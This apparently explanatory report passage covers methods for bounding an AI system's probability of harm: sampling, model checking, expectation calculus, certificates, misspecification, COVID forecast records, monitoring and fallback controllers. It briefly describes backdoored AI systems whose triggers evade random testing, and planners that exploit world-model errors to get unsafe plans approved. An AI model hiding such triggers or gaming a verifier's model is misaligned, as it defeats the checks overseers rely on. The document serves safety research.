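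On 2,949 real images of 21 household objects, 3DP3's estimates were accurate to within half a centimetre more often than DenseFusion's for 17 objects, less often for three, and equally often for one. For a bowl, 93 per cent of 3DP3's estimates were this accurate, compared with 50 per cent of DenseFusion's. For a large clamp, the figures were 68 and 25 per cent, and for a coffee can, 74 and 84 per cent. With a tolerance of two centimetres, the two methods were nearly equal for most objects.

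The advantage was larger on synthetic images with unfamiliar viewpoints, where 3DP3 did not use DenseFusion's estimates. But for a partly hidden sugar box, both methods were nearly always off by more than half a centimetre. 3DP3 was also about 20 times slower, and its model lets objects pass through one another and does not account for whether a stack would stand up.

These experiments compare a best estimate with the true position. They don't measure whether the posterior's uncertainty is accurate, which would also matter for a robot that had to avoid a fragile object. Gothoskar and colleagues gave the software a list of the objects in each scene, whereas a robot in a kitchen would have to identify them itself.

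### A digital twin with uncertain physics

A camera can show where a block is, but little about how heavy or slippery it is. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a digital twin, a simulation that software keeps aligned with a real scene. Before a robot puts an object down, the twin simulates several possible placements, drawing different values for properties such as mass and friction for each one. It then favours placements that rarely end in a collapse.

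One of Hu and colleagues' tests shows why a single best estimate can be misleading. A block on a 29-degree slope slides if the friction coefficient is below tan 29°, or 0.554. The best estimate is 0.60, so a twin that uses only this value predicts that the block will stay put. But given the spread they assume, the friction has roughly a one in four chance of being too low. Four random draws include at least one slide about 68 per cent of the time, which is often enough to steer the robot to a safer place.

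They compared methods in a simulation of the robot, running 360 trials in which objects could tip over and 179 in which objects could slide. A separate physics engine determined the outcome of each trial.

| Method | Failures from tipping | Failures from sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Physics with a single best estimate | 25.8% | 16.2% |
| Physics with four random draws | 18.3% | 11.7% |
| Shape only, with an allowance for inaccurate placement | 0.3% | 32.9% |

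Sampling an object's mass and friction from a probabilistic model reduced both tipping and sliding, but a simple geometric safety margin, which kept objects well away from the edge, worked better against tipping and almost eliminated it. The margin didn't help with sliding, because friction can't be determined from an object's shape. In a simpler test without the robot arm, combining the margin with random sampling reduced failures to 0.5 per cent for tipping and 2.9 per cent for sliding.

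Eight people tried to stack real objects with the robot, succeeding in 19 of 24 attempts with the twin's guidance and 17 of 24 without it. This difference is too small to support a conclusion. The guidance also moved objects to safer positions automatically, so the study can't show whether seeing the predictions helped.

Hu and colleagues explain how the twin could update its estimate of friction after an object is observed sliding, but they have not implemented this, so the twin currently relies on its prior alone. In live use, a vision-language model supplies that prior by estimating each property from the scene, with a confidence level that sets the spread. The simulated trials used fixed values instead, so they don't show whether the model's estimates are good enough for a robot to rely on.

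## Bounding the probability of harm

A safety specification may allow one harmful outcome in a million uses, a far stricter limit than any of these experiments tested. An engineer can estimate the probability of harm by running the world model many times, or prove from the program itself that the probability can't exceed a certain number. A correct proof avoids the risk of a wrong estimate from an unlucky sample of runs, but both methods can be wrong about the real world if the model is wrong.

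Dalrymple and colleagues count formal proofs and sound upper bounds as quantitative guarantees. Where nobody can find a proof, they also accept estimates of a bound that converge as computing time grows. As with Markov chain Monte Carlo, such convergence is a much weaker guarantee than a proof or a sound bound.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a tester runs a model N times, independently, and sees no failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

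(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

If the failure rate were above this limit, the tester would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Establishing a limit of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million runs without a failure, and the three million miles for the self-driving car came from the same calculation. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent increases the number of runs only to 6.9 million, whereas lowering the limit to one in a billion at 95 per cent confidence increases it to 3 billion.

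The tester has to choose N in advance and count every failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/N. If the tester starts again after each failure and reports only a clean record, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one clean record in 20 attempts.

The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could give an AI system a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. Millions of random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knew the trigger could cause a failure every time.

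### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed by simulating failures more often than they would occur and weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose that the strength of a crosswind follows a standard normal distribution, and that an aircraft leaves the runway if a gust from the right exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10 per cent.

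If the software instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, half the runs fail. Each failed run with a gust of strength z gets the weight

W = exp(−4.75z + 4.75²/2),

which is the ratio of the original density to the new one. Safe runs count as zero, and the average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. About 540 runs now give the same 10 per cent standard error.

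This works because the engineer knew which gusts were dangerous. Suppose a gust from the left of more than 4 standard deviations would also push the aircraft off the runway, but nobody has noticed. The true probability is then 32 times as high. But the new distribution produces such a gust only about once in 10¹⁸ runs, so the software will still report one in a million, with a small standard error. The estimate remains unbiased only because such a run would be given an enormous weight, but in practice it will never occur.

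A common precaution is to draw some runs, say a tenth, from the original distribution. This keeps every weight below 10, but only those runs have a realistic chance of revealing a kind of failure that nobody suspected. Showing that the probability of such a failure is below a given limit therefore takes ten times as many runs as ordinary sampling. Importance sampling works well for estimating the probability of known failures, but it is a poor way to show that there are no others. The search method VerifAI used to find the runway crossing can also miss other failures, because it can concentrate on the first kind it finds.

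Splitting, another method for rare events, copies the runs that get close to failure and continues each copy separately. If failure requires passing through six stages, and one run in ten gets through each stage, 1,000 runs per stage can estimate a one-in-a-million probability. Splitting helps little with failures that happen suddenly, without intermediate stages.

### Model checking

A proof has to cover the runs that sampling misses. Consider a controller that tries to close a valve before a tank overflows:

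```
state = "open"
while state == "open":
    state = sample({"closed": 0.900, "overflow": 0.001, "open": 0.099})
```

Each attempt closes the valve with probability 0.9, ends in an overflow with probability 0.001, and otherwise leaves the valve open for another attempt. If x is the probability that the tank eventually overflows, then

x = 0.001 + 0.099x, so x = 0.001/0.901 ≈ 0.00111.

Probabilistic model checkers, such as the research tools PRISM and Storm, set up an equation like this for every state of a system. The user supplies a finite model and a property, such as "the probability of an overflow is at most 0.002". The tool returns the probability and reports whether the property holds. If the model leaves some choices open, as a Markov decision process does, the tool finds the highest and lowest probabilities over every way of making those choices.

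Model checkers often solve the equations by repeated updating, which doesn't always give a proved bound. Suppose each attempt leaves the valve open with probability 0.999999, and closing and overflowing are equally likely otherwise. The true probability of an overflow is one half, but a tool that starts from zero gets 0.0000005 from its first update. If it is set to stop when an update changes the answer by less than 0.000001, it will stop there. PRISM and Storm can also update from above and continue until the upper and lower values nearly meet, and a safety case should use this option.

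The number of states is the main limit, as it was for the epidemic in a town of 1,000 people. Tools can sometimes store large models compactly if the states follow a regular pattern. If the valve program also counted its attempts, it would have infinitely many states, because the count has no upper limit.

### Expectation calculus

Expectation calculus can handle such loops because it doesn't list the states. It starts with a quantity of interest at the end of the program, here 1 for an overflow and 0 for a closed valve, and works backwards, calculating the expected value of that quantity just before each statement runs. At a random choice, for instance, it takes the weighted average of the possible results.

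Working backwards through an unbounded loop would never end, so the user proposes an upper bound u and checks it against a single pass:

0.900 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 + 0.099u ≤ u.

With u = 0.0012, the left side is about 0.00112, so the inequality holds. This proves that the probability of an overflow is at most 0.0012, however many attempts the controller makes. After any number of passes, the probability that an overflow has happened, plus u times the probability that the loop is still running, is at most u.

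Lower bounds need an extra argument about whether the loop ends. If every attempt left the valve open, the condition would be u = u, which holds even for u = 1, although the tank would never overflow.

The method takes a program, a quantity and a proposed bound, usually a formula in the program's variables, and proves a limit on the quantity's expected value. It covers almost any program, including those with open choices, but someone has to find the formula, so most published examples are short. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, discuss a related method in which the user supplies a template for the formula. They argue that finding the formula's shape is the hard part, because it requires a good understanding of the program.

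### Guaranteed bounds on a posterior

The valve program has no observations. When a program has observations, the software must also bound p(Y), the probability of the data, because it divides by this number. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) presents a tool for this called GuBPI. The user supplies a range of results and a program, which may use recursion and continuous distributions. GuBPI returns lower and upper bounds on the posterior probability of that range.

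GuBPI runs the program on whole intervals of values. For the poll of 100 voters, we can do the same by hand. Divide the possible vote shares into ten equal intervals and find the smallest and largest likelihood in each, relative to the peak at 0.51. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the smallest is 0.191 and the largest is 1. The sum over the intervals in which the candidate wins is between 0.191 and 1.191, and the sum over the others is between 0.085 and 1.065. The chance of winning is therefore

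- at least 0.191/(0.191 + 1.065) = 0.15, and
- at most 1.191/(1.191 + 0.085) = 0.93.

These limits are certain but nearly useless. They narrow to 0.54 and 0.62 with 100 intervals, and to 0.575 and 0.583 with 1,000. The exact answer is 0.579. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so ten separate electorates with 100 intervals each would require 10²⁰ combinations. In one test by Beutner and colleagues, adding a second dimension to a simple model increased GuBPI's running time from 39 seconds to four hours.

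Their hardest example is a pedestrian who is lost up to 3 km from home and walks random distances in random directions until they get there. A step counter then shows that they walked about 1.1 km, and the program infers where they started. The number of steps has no upper limit, so GuBPI follows each path to a fixed depth and uses worst-case limits beyond it. This took 84 minutes and proved that Pyro's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had given a wrong answer. Zaiser and colleagues explain that Pyro seems to assume, without documenting it, that every run makes the same number of random choices. Simulation-based calibration was still inconclusive after 32 hours.

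Software that produces guaranteed bounds can have bugs too. On three questions in another test, GuBPI's bounds contradicted those of an earlier tool that was also meant to give guaranteed results. For one question, the earlier tool's bounds on the probability were 55 and 56 per cent, while GuBPI's were 0.03 and 0.04 per cent. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI. Running such a simulation makes sense even when a proof is available, because it can reveal large errors with little computation.

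Bounds are much easier to compute if the language is more restrictive. Diabolo, the tool that Zaiser and colleagues built, allows loops and conditioning, but its variables can only be non-negative whole numbers. One of its test cases is a puzzle by Elchanan Mossel, which asks how many times we should expect to throw a die to get a 6, given that every throw is even. The answer is 1.5, because a long sequence would probably have included an odd number. Many people answer 3, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6.

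Diabolo's simpler method follows the loop for a fixed number of passes and then calculates the probability still in the loop. After five throws, sequences that ended in a 6 with no odd number have a total probability of 0.2490, and 0.0041 is still in the loop. The first throw is a 6 with probability 1/6. Given that every throw was even, the probability of only one throw is therefore between 0.1667/0.2531 and 0.1667/0.2490, or 0.659 and 0.669. GuBPI took 156 seconds to produce the same bounds that Diabolo produced in less than a millisecond.

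This method can't bound the average number of throws, because the remaining probability might belong to extremely long sequences. Diabolo's second method looks for a bound that shrinks by a constant factor with each additional throw. It put the average between 1.499 and 1.501. Diabolo found such a bound for 37 of 43 test programs, found none for five, and took too long on one.

Some of these bounds are much tighter than others. For one program with a true average of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, Diabolo took less than a second to find an upper limit only three times the true value. Sampling would be impractical for most quantities that small. But for a random walk in three dimensions, the lower and upper limits on the average were 9.4 and 685,000.

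### Certificates for controllers

Controllers of physical machines usually have continuous states and may run indefinitely. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, prove limits for such controllers with a supermartingale certificate. This is a function V that gives every state a number, with higher numbers for more dangerous states. It has to meet four conditions:

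1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 wherever the system can start.
3. V is at least λ in every unsafe state.
4. Until the system reaches its target or V exceeds λ, each step lowers the expected value of V by at least a fixed amount.

The system then reaches its target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with £1, can't go into debt, and never gets a favourable bet. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching £100.

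Suppose a cart starts 2 metres from its target, on a track that ends in a drop 10 metres from the target. At each step it moves 1 metre towards the target with probability 0.8 and 1 metre away with probability 0.2. The function V = 2^(x−2), where x is the cart's distance from the target, equals 1 at the start and 256 at the drop. Each step multiplies the expected value of V by 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. Because V decreases on average, this proves that the cart falls with probability at most 1/256.

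The exact probability is about 1 in 70,000, so this bound is very loose. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) proves a tighter bound that accounts for how long the system needs to reach danger. The cart needs at least eight steps to reach the drop, and V shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step on average, so the bound falls to 0.8⁸/256, or about 1 in 1,500.

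For harder problems, neural networks represent both the controller and V. The user must supply equations for how the system moves, the distribution of the random disturbances, and the starting, target and unsafe regions. The software returns a controller and a lower bound on its probability of success, if it can find them.

The 2023 paper tests this on a simulated agent that has to cross a square of nine rooms without touching certain walls. The software could not certify a single controller for the whole journey. It then divided the journey into stages, with up to four hours for each, and certified three stages that connected the start to the target. Their guaranteed success rates were 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, which multiply to about 33 per cent for the whole journey. The controller probably does much better than that, since none of the paths that Žikelić and colleagues plotted touched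 a wall. But the proof does not rule out failure two times in three, even though the agent has only two coordinates.

Ammann considers certificates promising because they are much easier to check than to find. An AI system could search for V and a small program could check it, so nobody would have to trust the AI. Diabolo already works similarly. A fast numerical solver proposes a bound, and Diabolo checks it with exact fractions.

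### Choices without probabilities

Expectation calculus can also handle nondeterminism, with one check for each option that the modeller leaves open. Suppose an operator can switch the valve to a second mode, in which each attempt causes an overflow with probability 0.0005 and leaves the valve open with probability 0.5. The proposed bound of 0.0012 then has to pass a second check:

0.0005 + 0.5 × 0.0012 = 0.0011 ≤ 0.0012.

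It passes, so the limit holds even if the operator changes modes after every attempt. A modeller can treat an attacker's input the same way. The proof then has to cover any backdoor's trigger, but a proof for all inputs is much harder to find.

Imprecise probability gives a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose two sensors each fail with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, and harm occurs only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is between 0.01² = 0.0001 and 0.03² = 0.0009. If nobody knows how the failures are related, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.03. It is 0 if the sensors never fail together, and 0.03 if each fails with probability 0.03 and they always fail together.

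A specification that allows harm with probability 0.001 is therefore met if the sensors are independent, but if they aren't, harm could be 30 times more likely than it allows. Testing each sensor separately would narrow the range of 0.01 to 0.03 for its failure rate but wouldn't measure the dependence between the sensors. The engineers would have to test both together, and by the 3/N rule they would need about 3,000 tests without both sensors failing at once. An ordinary probabilistic program could hide the problem if it drew the two failure rates independently and uniformly from their range and assumed independent failures, because it would then report a probability of harm of only 0.0004.

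A language for imprecise probability also has to track which unknowns are the same. Suppose a vehicle chooses between two lanes by tossing a fair coin, and one lane contains an obstacle, but the probability that it is in either lane is unknown. As long as the obstacle's position doesn't depend on the coin, the vehicle hits it with probability exactly one half. But if the program makes the unknown choice separately in each branch of an `if` statement, an analysis may treat the two choices as different unknowns. The obstacle could then always be in the lane the vehicle chooses, or never, so the probability of a collision could be anything from 0 to 1.

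*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) solves this by giving each unknown choice a name. Two choices with the same name always have the same result, so the answer for the vehicle stays at one half wherever the programmer puts those choices. If the obstacle could react to the vehicle, the programmer would use two names and get the wide range. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that their bounds are never wider, and sometimes narrower, than those of the standard approach, which represents a program as a set of possible distributions. Their language is only a theoretical core, with no recursion or `observe` statement, so it couldn't yet express the epidemic models in this report.

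### Expressive languages and provable programs

The methods of proof differ in the programs they cover and in what they can prove about them.

| Method | Programs covered | Result | Scale or hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Finitely many states, open choices allowed | Probability of an event, or its highest and lowest values | Hundreds of thousands of states are manageable |
| Expectation calculus | Almost any, if someone finds a suitable formula | Limit on an expected value | Mostly short programs |
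| GuBPI | Recursion, continuous values, conditioning | Limits on posterior probabilities | Lost pedestrian, 84 minutes |
| Diabolo | Loops and conditioning, whole numbers only | Limits on probabilities and often averages | Three-dimensional random walk, about five minutes, very wide limits |
| Supermartingale certificates | Controllers with continuous states and known random disturbances | Lower limit on the probability of success | Nine rooms in two dimensions, 33 per cent |

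No method can give useful bounds for every program in a universal language. A program could run a second program and cause harm if, and only if, the second program halts. The probability of harm is then either 1 or 0. A method that could always estimate this probability to within 0.4 could decide which programs halt, which no algorithm can do. Any sound method must therefore return very wide bounds, or no answer, for some programs.

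Recent work has extended what software can prove automatically. Zaiser and colleagues, who presented Diabolo at a conference in 2025, believe that earlier automatic tools could not handle 18 of their test programs. They gave up continuous distributions to handle these programs. Ammann's 2026 plan for Safeguarded AI aims to extend verification from discrete to continuous systems, and from ordinary to imprecise probabilities. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and has not yet achieved these goals.

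For now, a proved limit of one in a million is realistic for a small component such as the valve controller, but not for a simulator as large as FRED or Sherpa. Engineers can sometimes prove an upper limit for a simpler model that is a sound abstraction of the detailed one. The limit then also holds for the detailed model, but it may be too high to meet the specification.

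## When the model does not match the world

Every limit on the probability of harm in the previous section depends on a model. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters describes the real system. Inference software doesn't detect misspecification, because it assumes that one of the settings is right and works out which ones the data favour. Its answer can therefore be precise but wrong, even if the computation has no errors.

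### The least bad parameters

Suppose a machine fails in 10 of 1,000 trials. A program that assumes a constant failure rate, with a uniform prior, gives the posterior Beta(11, 991), with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. If winter weather then raises the true rate to 5 per cent, the posterior still puts the chance of a rate that high at about three in a trillion. That conclusion was reasonable for the old conditions, but it does not apply to the new ones because the program has no variable for the weather.

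More data won't fix this. If the next 1,000 trials produce 50 failures, the program pools all 2,000 trials and reports a rate between 2.3 and 3.8 per cent, which excludes both the old rate and the new one. If the machine spends equal time in the two conditions for 200,000 trials, the interval shrinks to between 2.93 and 3.07 per cent, around a rate that the machine doesn't have in either condition.

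For n independent observations, the posterior for a parameter setting θ is

p(θ | Y) ∝ p(θ) exp(n L(θ)),

where L(θ) is the average log probability that the model gives to an observation under that setting. Because n multiplies L, a setting with a slightly lower L falls behind exponentially as data come in. The posterior therefore settles on the setting with the highest L, which is also the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real distribution. In a correct model, that is the true setting. In a misspecified model, it is only the least bad one, but the interval around it usually shrinks all the same.

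A setting that gives the best fit on average may still be terrible for safety. Suppose the strength of gusts follows a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution, and an engineer fits a normal model. With enough data, the model learns the mean and standard deviation exactly. But it puts the chance of a gust more than 5 standard deviations above the mean at 1 in 3.5 million, when the real chance is about 1 in 2,400. Because such gusts are rare, this error hardly worsens the average fit.

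### The record of COVID-19 forecasts

Epidemic forecasters have left an unusually good public record of how often their prediction intervals contained the actual outcome. From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run by a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with the CDC, collected and archived forecasts every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 deaths with the actual numbers over the 79 weeks to October 2021.

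For half of the models, the 95 per cent intervals contained the outcome at most 78 per cent of the time, and for three models less than 35 per cent of the time. Only three models in the paper's table had coverage within five percentage points of 95 per cent.

| Model | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which predicts the same number of deaths as last week | 88% | 1.00 |
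| Ensemble, which combines all eligible models | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes, the most accurate single model | 93% | 0.63 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID, based on the model behind GLEaMviz | 71% | 0.77 |
| UCLA-SuEIR, with the lowest coverage | 31% | 1.37 |

The error measure penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside an interval, with a larger penalty the further outside they fall. The baseline estimated its uncertainty from past week-to-week changes and contained no epidemiology. Yet only three models had better coverage than the baseline, and nine had errors at least as large.

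Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the error at one week, mostly because the models underestimated how far deaths could rise. Coverage barely changed between one and four weeks for most models. A forecaster can keep coverage steady by widening the intervals, but wide intervals are less useful to a hospital.

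The forecasts were also less reliable in some periods than the averages suggest. The models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, even the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained the outcome less than 80 per cent of the time. A safety case that quoted the overall figure of 90 per cent would overstate how reliable the forecasts were during waves, when people most needed them.

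Case forecasts did worse than death forecasts. Deaths lag infections, so a death forecast is based partly on infections that have already happened, while a case forecast has to predict newer infections, some of which haven't happened yet. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that coverage of the 95 per cent intervals fell below 50 per cent as cases grew in the winter wave of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the reported numbers were outside the intervals in most places, even one week ahead.

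The Hub has since moved on to forecasting hospital admissions. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes weekly submissions from dozens of teams, with the ensemble still the standard to beat. The top individual models include regressions on recent values, a machine-learning method, and Bayesian models built on the renewal equation. Cramer and colleagues found a similar mix among the best models for forecasting deaths. Models that describe how infections spread seem to produce competitive short-term forecasts, but they haven't had a decisive advantage over other models.

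### When people change their behaviour

The Hub asked teams to allow for every way the epidemic might change, but only 7 of the 28 models of deaths and 3 of the 26 models of cases explicitly assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

The renewal equation shows how quickly a wrong assumption about behaviour can make a forecast inaccurate. Suppose each infection leads to the next after exactly 6.5 days. A model holds R at 0.9, but people start meeting more often and R rises to 1.2. After one week, the true number of new infections is 1.4 times the forecast. After four weeks, it is 3.5 times the forecast, because the error compounds with each round of infection.

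Behaviour explains only part of the Hub's errors. New variants and irregular reporting also contributed, and the models differed in too many ways to separate the causes cleanly.

People may also react to the forecast itself. If they hear that hospitals will be full in three weeks, they may stay at home, and the forecast will turn out too high. An AI system that advises on lifting restrictions would have the same effect on a larger scale, since its advice is meant to change what people do. Its world model has to include the public's response to the advice, but past data may contain nothing similar.

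### Is the world too complex?

Some critics think problems like these rule out strong guarantees about anything outside a computer. Andrew Dickson, in a critique of formal verification for AI safety, argues that proofs can only cover simplified descriptions of the world, and that predicting physical outcomes also requires detailed data on the starting conditions, which are rarely available. In one of his examples, engineers proved that the Perseverance rover's landing software was free of certain errors, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case from biology in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

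Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies. One is that a world model should include uncertainty about the model itself, so that more doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. This is sound, but a modeller can only assign probabilities to alternatives that someone has thought of, and the program for the failing machine did not include the possibility that the weather mattered.

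They also argue that an AI system could only seriously threaten humanity if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. This argument has a gap, because a system following a plan only needs to predict one path and can correct its course on the way, whereas a verifier has to limit the harm from every outcome the plan might have. A system can also do serious damage by accident, without a reliable plan.

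Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good answer to anyone who would rather use testing alone, since testing also relies on assumptions. But it doesn't show that the explicit assumptions are accurate enough to support a particular number.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose leaving human behaviour unspecified, which avoids the need for exact predictions. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and others, develops this idea. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature or using complete data on the starting conditions. Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to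 model, but three extra springs approximated it well enough. However, nobody has proved a limit on the error of that approximation, and a missed ball does little harm.

It is difficult to choose a set of behaviours wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. Suppose R is 0.9 and the modeller allows for people's contacts halving or doubling. R can then be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.8. At the upper end, new infections grow more than 200-fold in 60 days if we ignore immunity, so the verifier would never approve lifting restrictions. A narrower range would let the verifier approve more actions, but somebody would have to justify that range. A commenter on Ammann's response asked how anyone could produce such a set for human psychology, a fair question about any system that talks to people.

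Ammann responds to objections like Hatfield-Dodds's by proposing narrower checks. To show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests, scientists could test whether any of its proteins would let it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It might work for that one question if the protein predictions erred only on the side of caution, but it wouldn't show whether a virus could kill crops.

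The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Ammann accepts that the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on individual people's actions when these don't average out, and those are the cases where Dickson's objection is strongest.

### Errors that add up step by step

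Dalrymple and colleagues give what they call a very simple example of how to allow for model error. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and someone proves that a policy meets its specification in the model for n steps. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.37. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 minutes.

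The real chance of staying safe could be much higher, because many model errors are harmless, but we can't conclude that from this argument. The formula also requires the error probability at each step to be at most e given that the model has been right so far. If we know only that the overall error probability at each step is at most e, and not how the errors are related, the best lower limit is 1 − ne, which is zero in this example.

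One workable way to define the error of a probabilistic model is as a bound, e, on how far its probability for any event can differ from the real one at each step. Each step can then add up to e to the probability of harm that the proof allows. Suppose a model-based proof puts the probability of harm at no more than one in a million over 1,000 steps, and e is 0.00001. The real-world limit is then about 1 in 100, and nearly all of it comes from e, so a better proof would make no noticeable difference. To keep the contribution of model error down to one in a million, e would have to be one in a billion.

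Dalrymple and colleagues don't say where e comes from. It could come from test records, but by the 3/N rule, showing that e is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000 steps without a model error, in conditions that match future use. Someone also has to recognise model errors when they happen, which is hard because a failure that had a 1 per cent chance under the model may just be bad luck. Engineers may be able to collect this much evidence for manufactured parts. Where they can't, experts can estimate e, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as their judgement.

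The record of epidemic forecasting gives a rough idea of the size of e. Suppose a world model treats any outcome outside a 95 per cent forecast interval as impossible. With the Hub's ensemble, it would have been wrong about deaths 10 per cent of the time. But e has to cover the worst weeks, and in the growth phases the intervals for cases missed more than half of the outcomes. With e = 0.5, the assurance after nine weekly steps is 0.2 per cent.

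Verifying a system for a shorter period at a time improves overall assurance only if the check between periods catches errors in the model before they do harm. With e = 0.001, the assurance over 10 steps is 99 per cent, but without effective checks it falls back to 37 per cent over 100 such periods in a row.

### Predictive checks and combinations of models

A predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. In the machine example, the two batches of 1,000 trials had 10 and 50 failures. If pairs of batches were simulated with a single constant rate, they would differ by 40 or more failures in about one in a million simulations, so the check shows that the rate changed.

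However, the analyst has to choose what to compare, and tends to miss faults they didn't think to look for. The total of 60 failures is exactly what the fitted model predicts, so a check on the total would find nothing wrong. In the gust example, checking the standard deviation would find no problem either, but checking the most extreme value probably would. Among 1,000 gusts, that value is typically about 5 standard deviations from the mean under the Laplace distribution and about 3.4 under the normal.

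Predictive checks also need data from the conditions that matter. Before winter, the constant-rate model would have passed any reasonable check, because the rate was still constant.

Using several models protects against relying on a single bad one. The Hub's ensemble had a lower average error than any of its members, although it was rarely the best for any particular forecast. But all the models can be wrong in the same way, and the ensemble also predicted too few deaths when waves were rising.

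How the models are combined also matters. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by p(Y), the probability it gave to the data. If one wrong model gives each observation a probability 1 per cent higher than another wrong model, it outweighs the other by about 21,000 to 1 after 1,000 observations. The average is then effectively a single model and no longer protects against that model being wrong. Requiring a safety claim to hold in every plausible model is more cautious, though it has the same drawback as leaving human behaviour open.

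### Monitoring and a safe fallback

If nobody can rule out a change in advance, the next best option is to detect it quickly. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Ammann recommends monitoring a deployed system for signs that its model is wrong, as an additional layer of defence.

A monitor for the machine could raise an alarm once recent trials favour a failure rate of 5 per cent over 1 per cent by 1,000 to 1. After the change, this takes about 170 trials on average, and the machine will have failed eight or nine times by then. That may be acceptable for a machine that drops parcels, but not for one that could release a toxic gas, where the monitor would have to track an earlier sign, such as rising pressure.

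Another commenter on Ammann's response called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a good objection to a guarantee about the world itself, but not to one that depends on a model, because monitoring tests whether the model still matches the world.

Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which determines when a backup should take over. It pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. A verifier checks, a couple of steps ahead, whether the cautious controller could still recover. If it couldn't, the cautious controller takes over immediately. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe.

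A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a backup controller that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. The advanced controller may therefore keep driving as long as at least 40 metres will remain clear after its next steps. But that distance comes from a model of the brakes and the road. If ice reduces the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 200 metres. A monitor that detects ice only when the car brakes will detect it too late. The backup controller therefore needs its own world model, although a model of braking is much simpler than a model of traffic.

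Some systems have no good fallback. If an AI adviser recommends lifting epidemic restrictions and the model is wrong, the government can reimpose them, but the people infected in the meantime will still need hospital beds.

### Plans that exploit the model's errors

The errors described so far do not depend on what the AI system does. But a search for good plans tends to find the places where the model is wrong, as Wood and colleagues warned about very detailed epidemic policies. World models share a weakness that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss for safety specifications as Goodhart's law: a measure that usually tracks what people care about can stop doing so when a system optimises for it.

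Suppose a system considers 1,000 plans, each with a real 2 per cent risk of harm, and the specification allows 1 per cent. The model's risk estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A plan chosen at random would pass about 2 per cent of the time, but the plan with the lowest estimate will typically appear to have a risk of 0.4 per cent. A system that picks the safest-looking plan will therefore almost certainly get a dangerous one approved, even without any intention to deceive. The value of e measured on ordinary plans would be far too low for the plans this system proposes.

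An attacker can deliberately exploit a mismatch between the model and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have already hacked formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In a RowHammer attack, a program accesses the same row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the software stores there, so the attack can succeed even though every step of the proof is valid.

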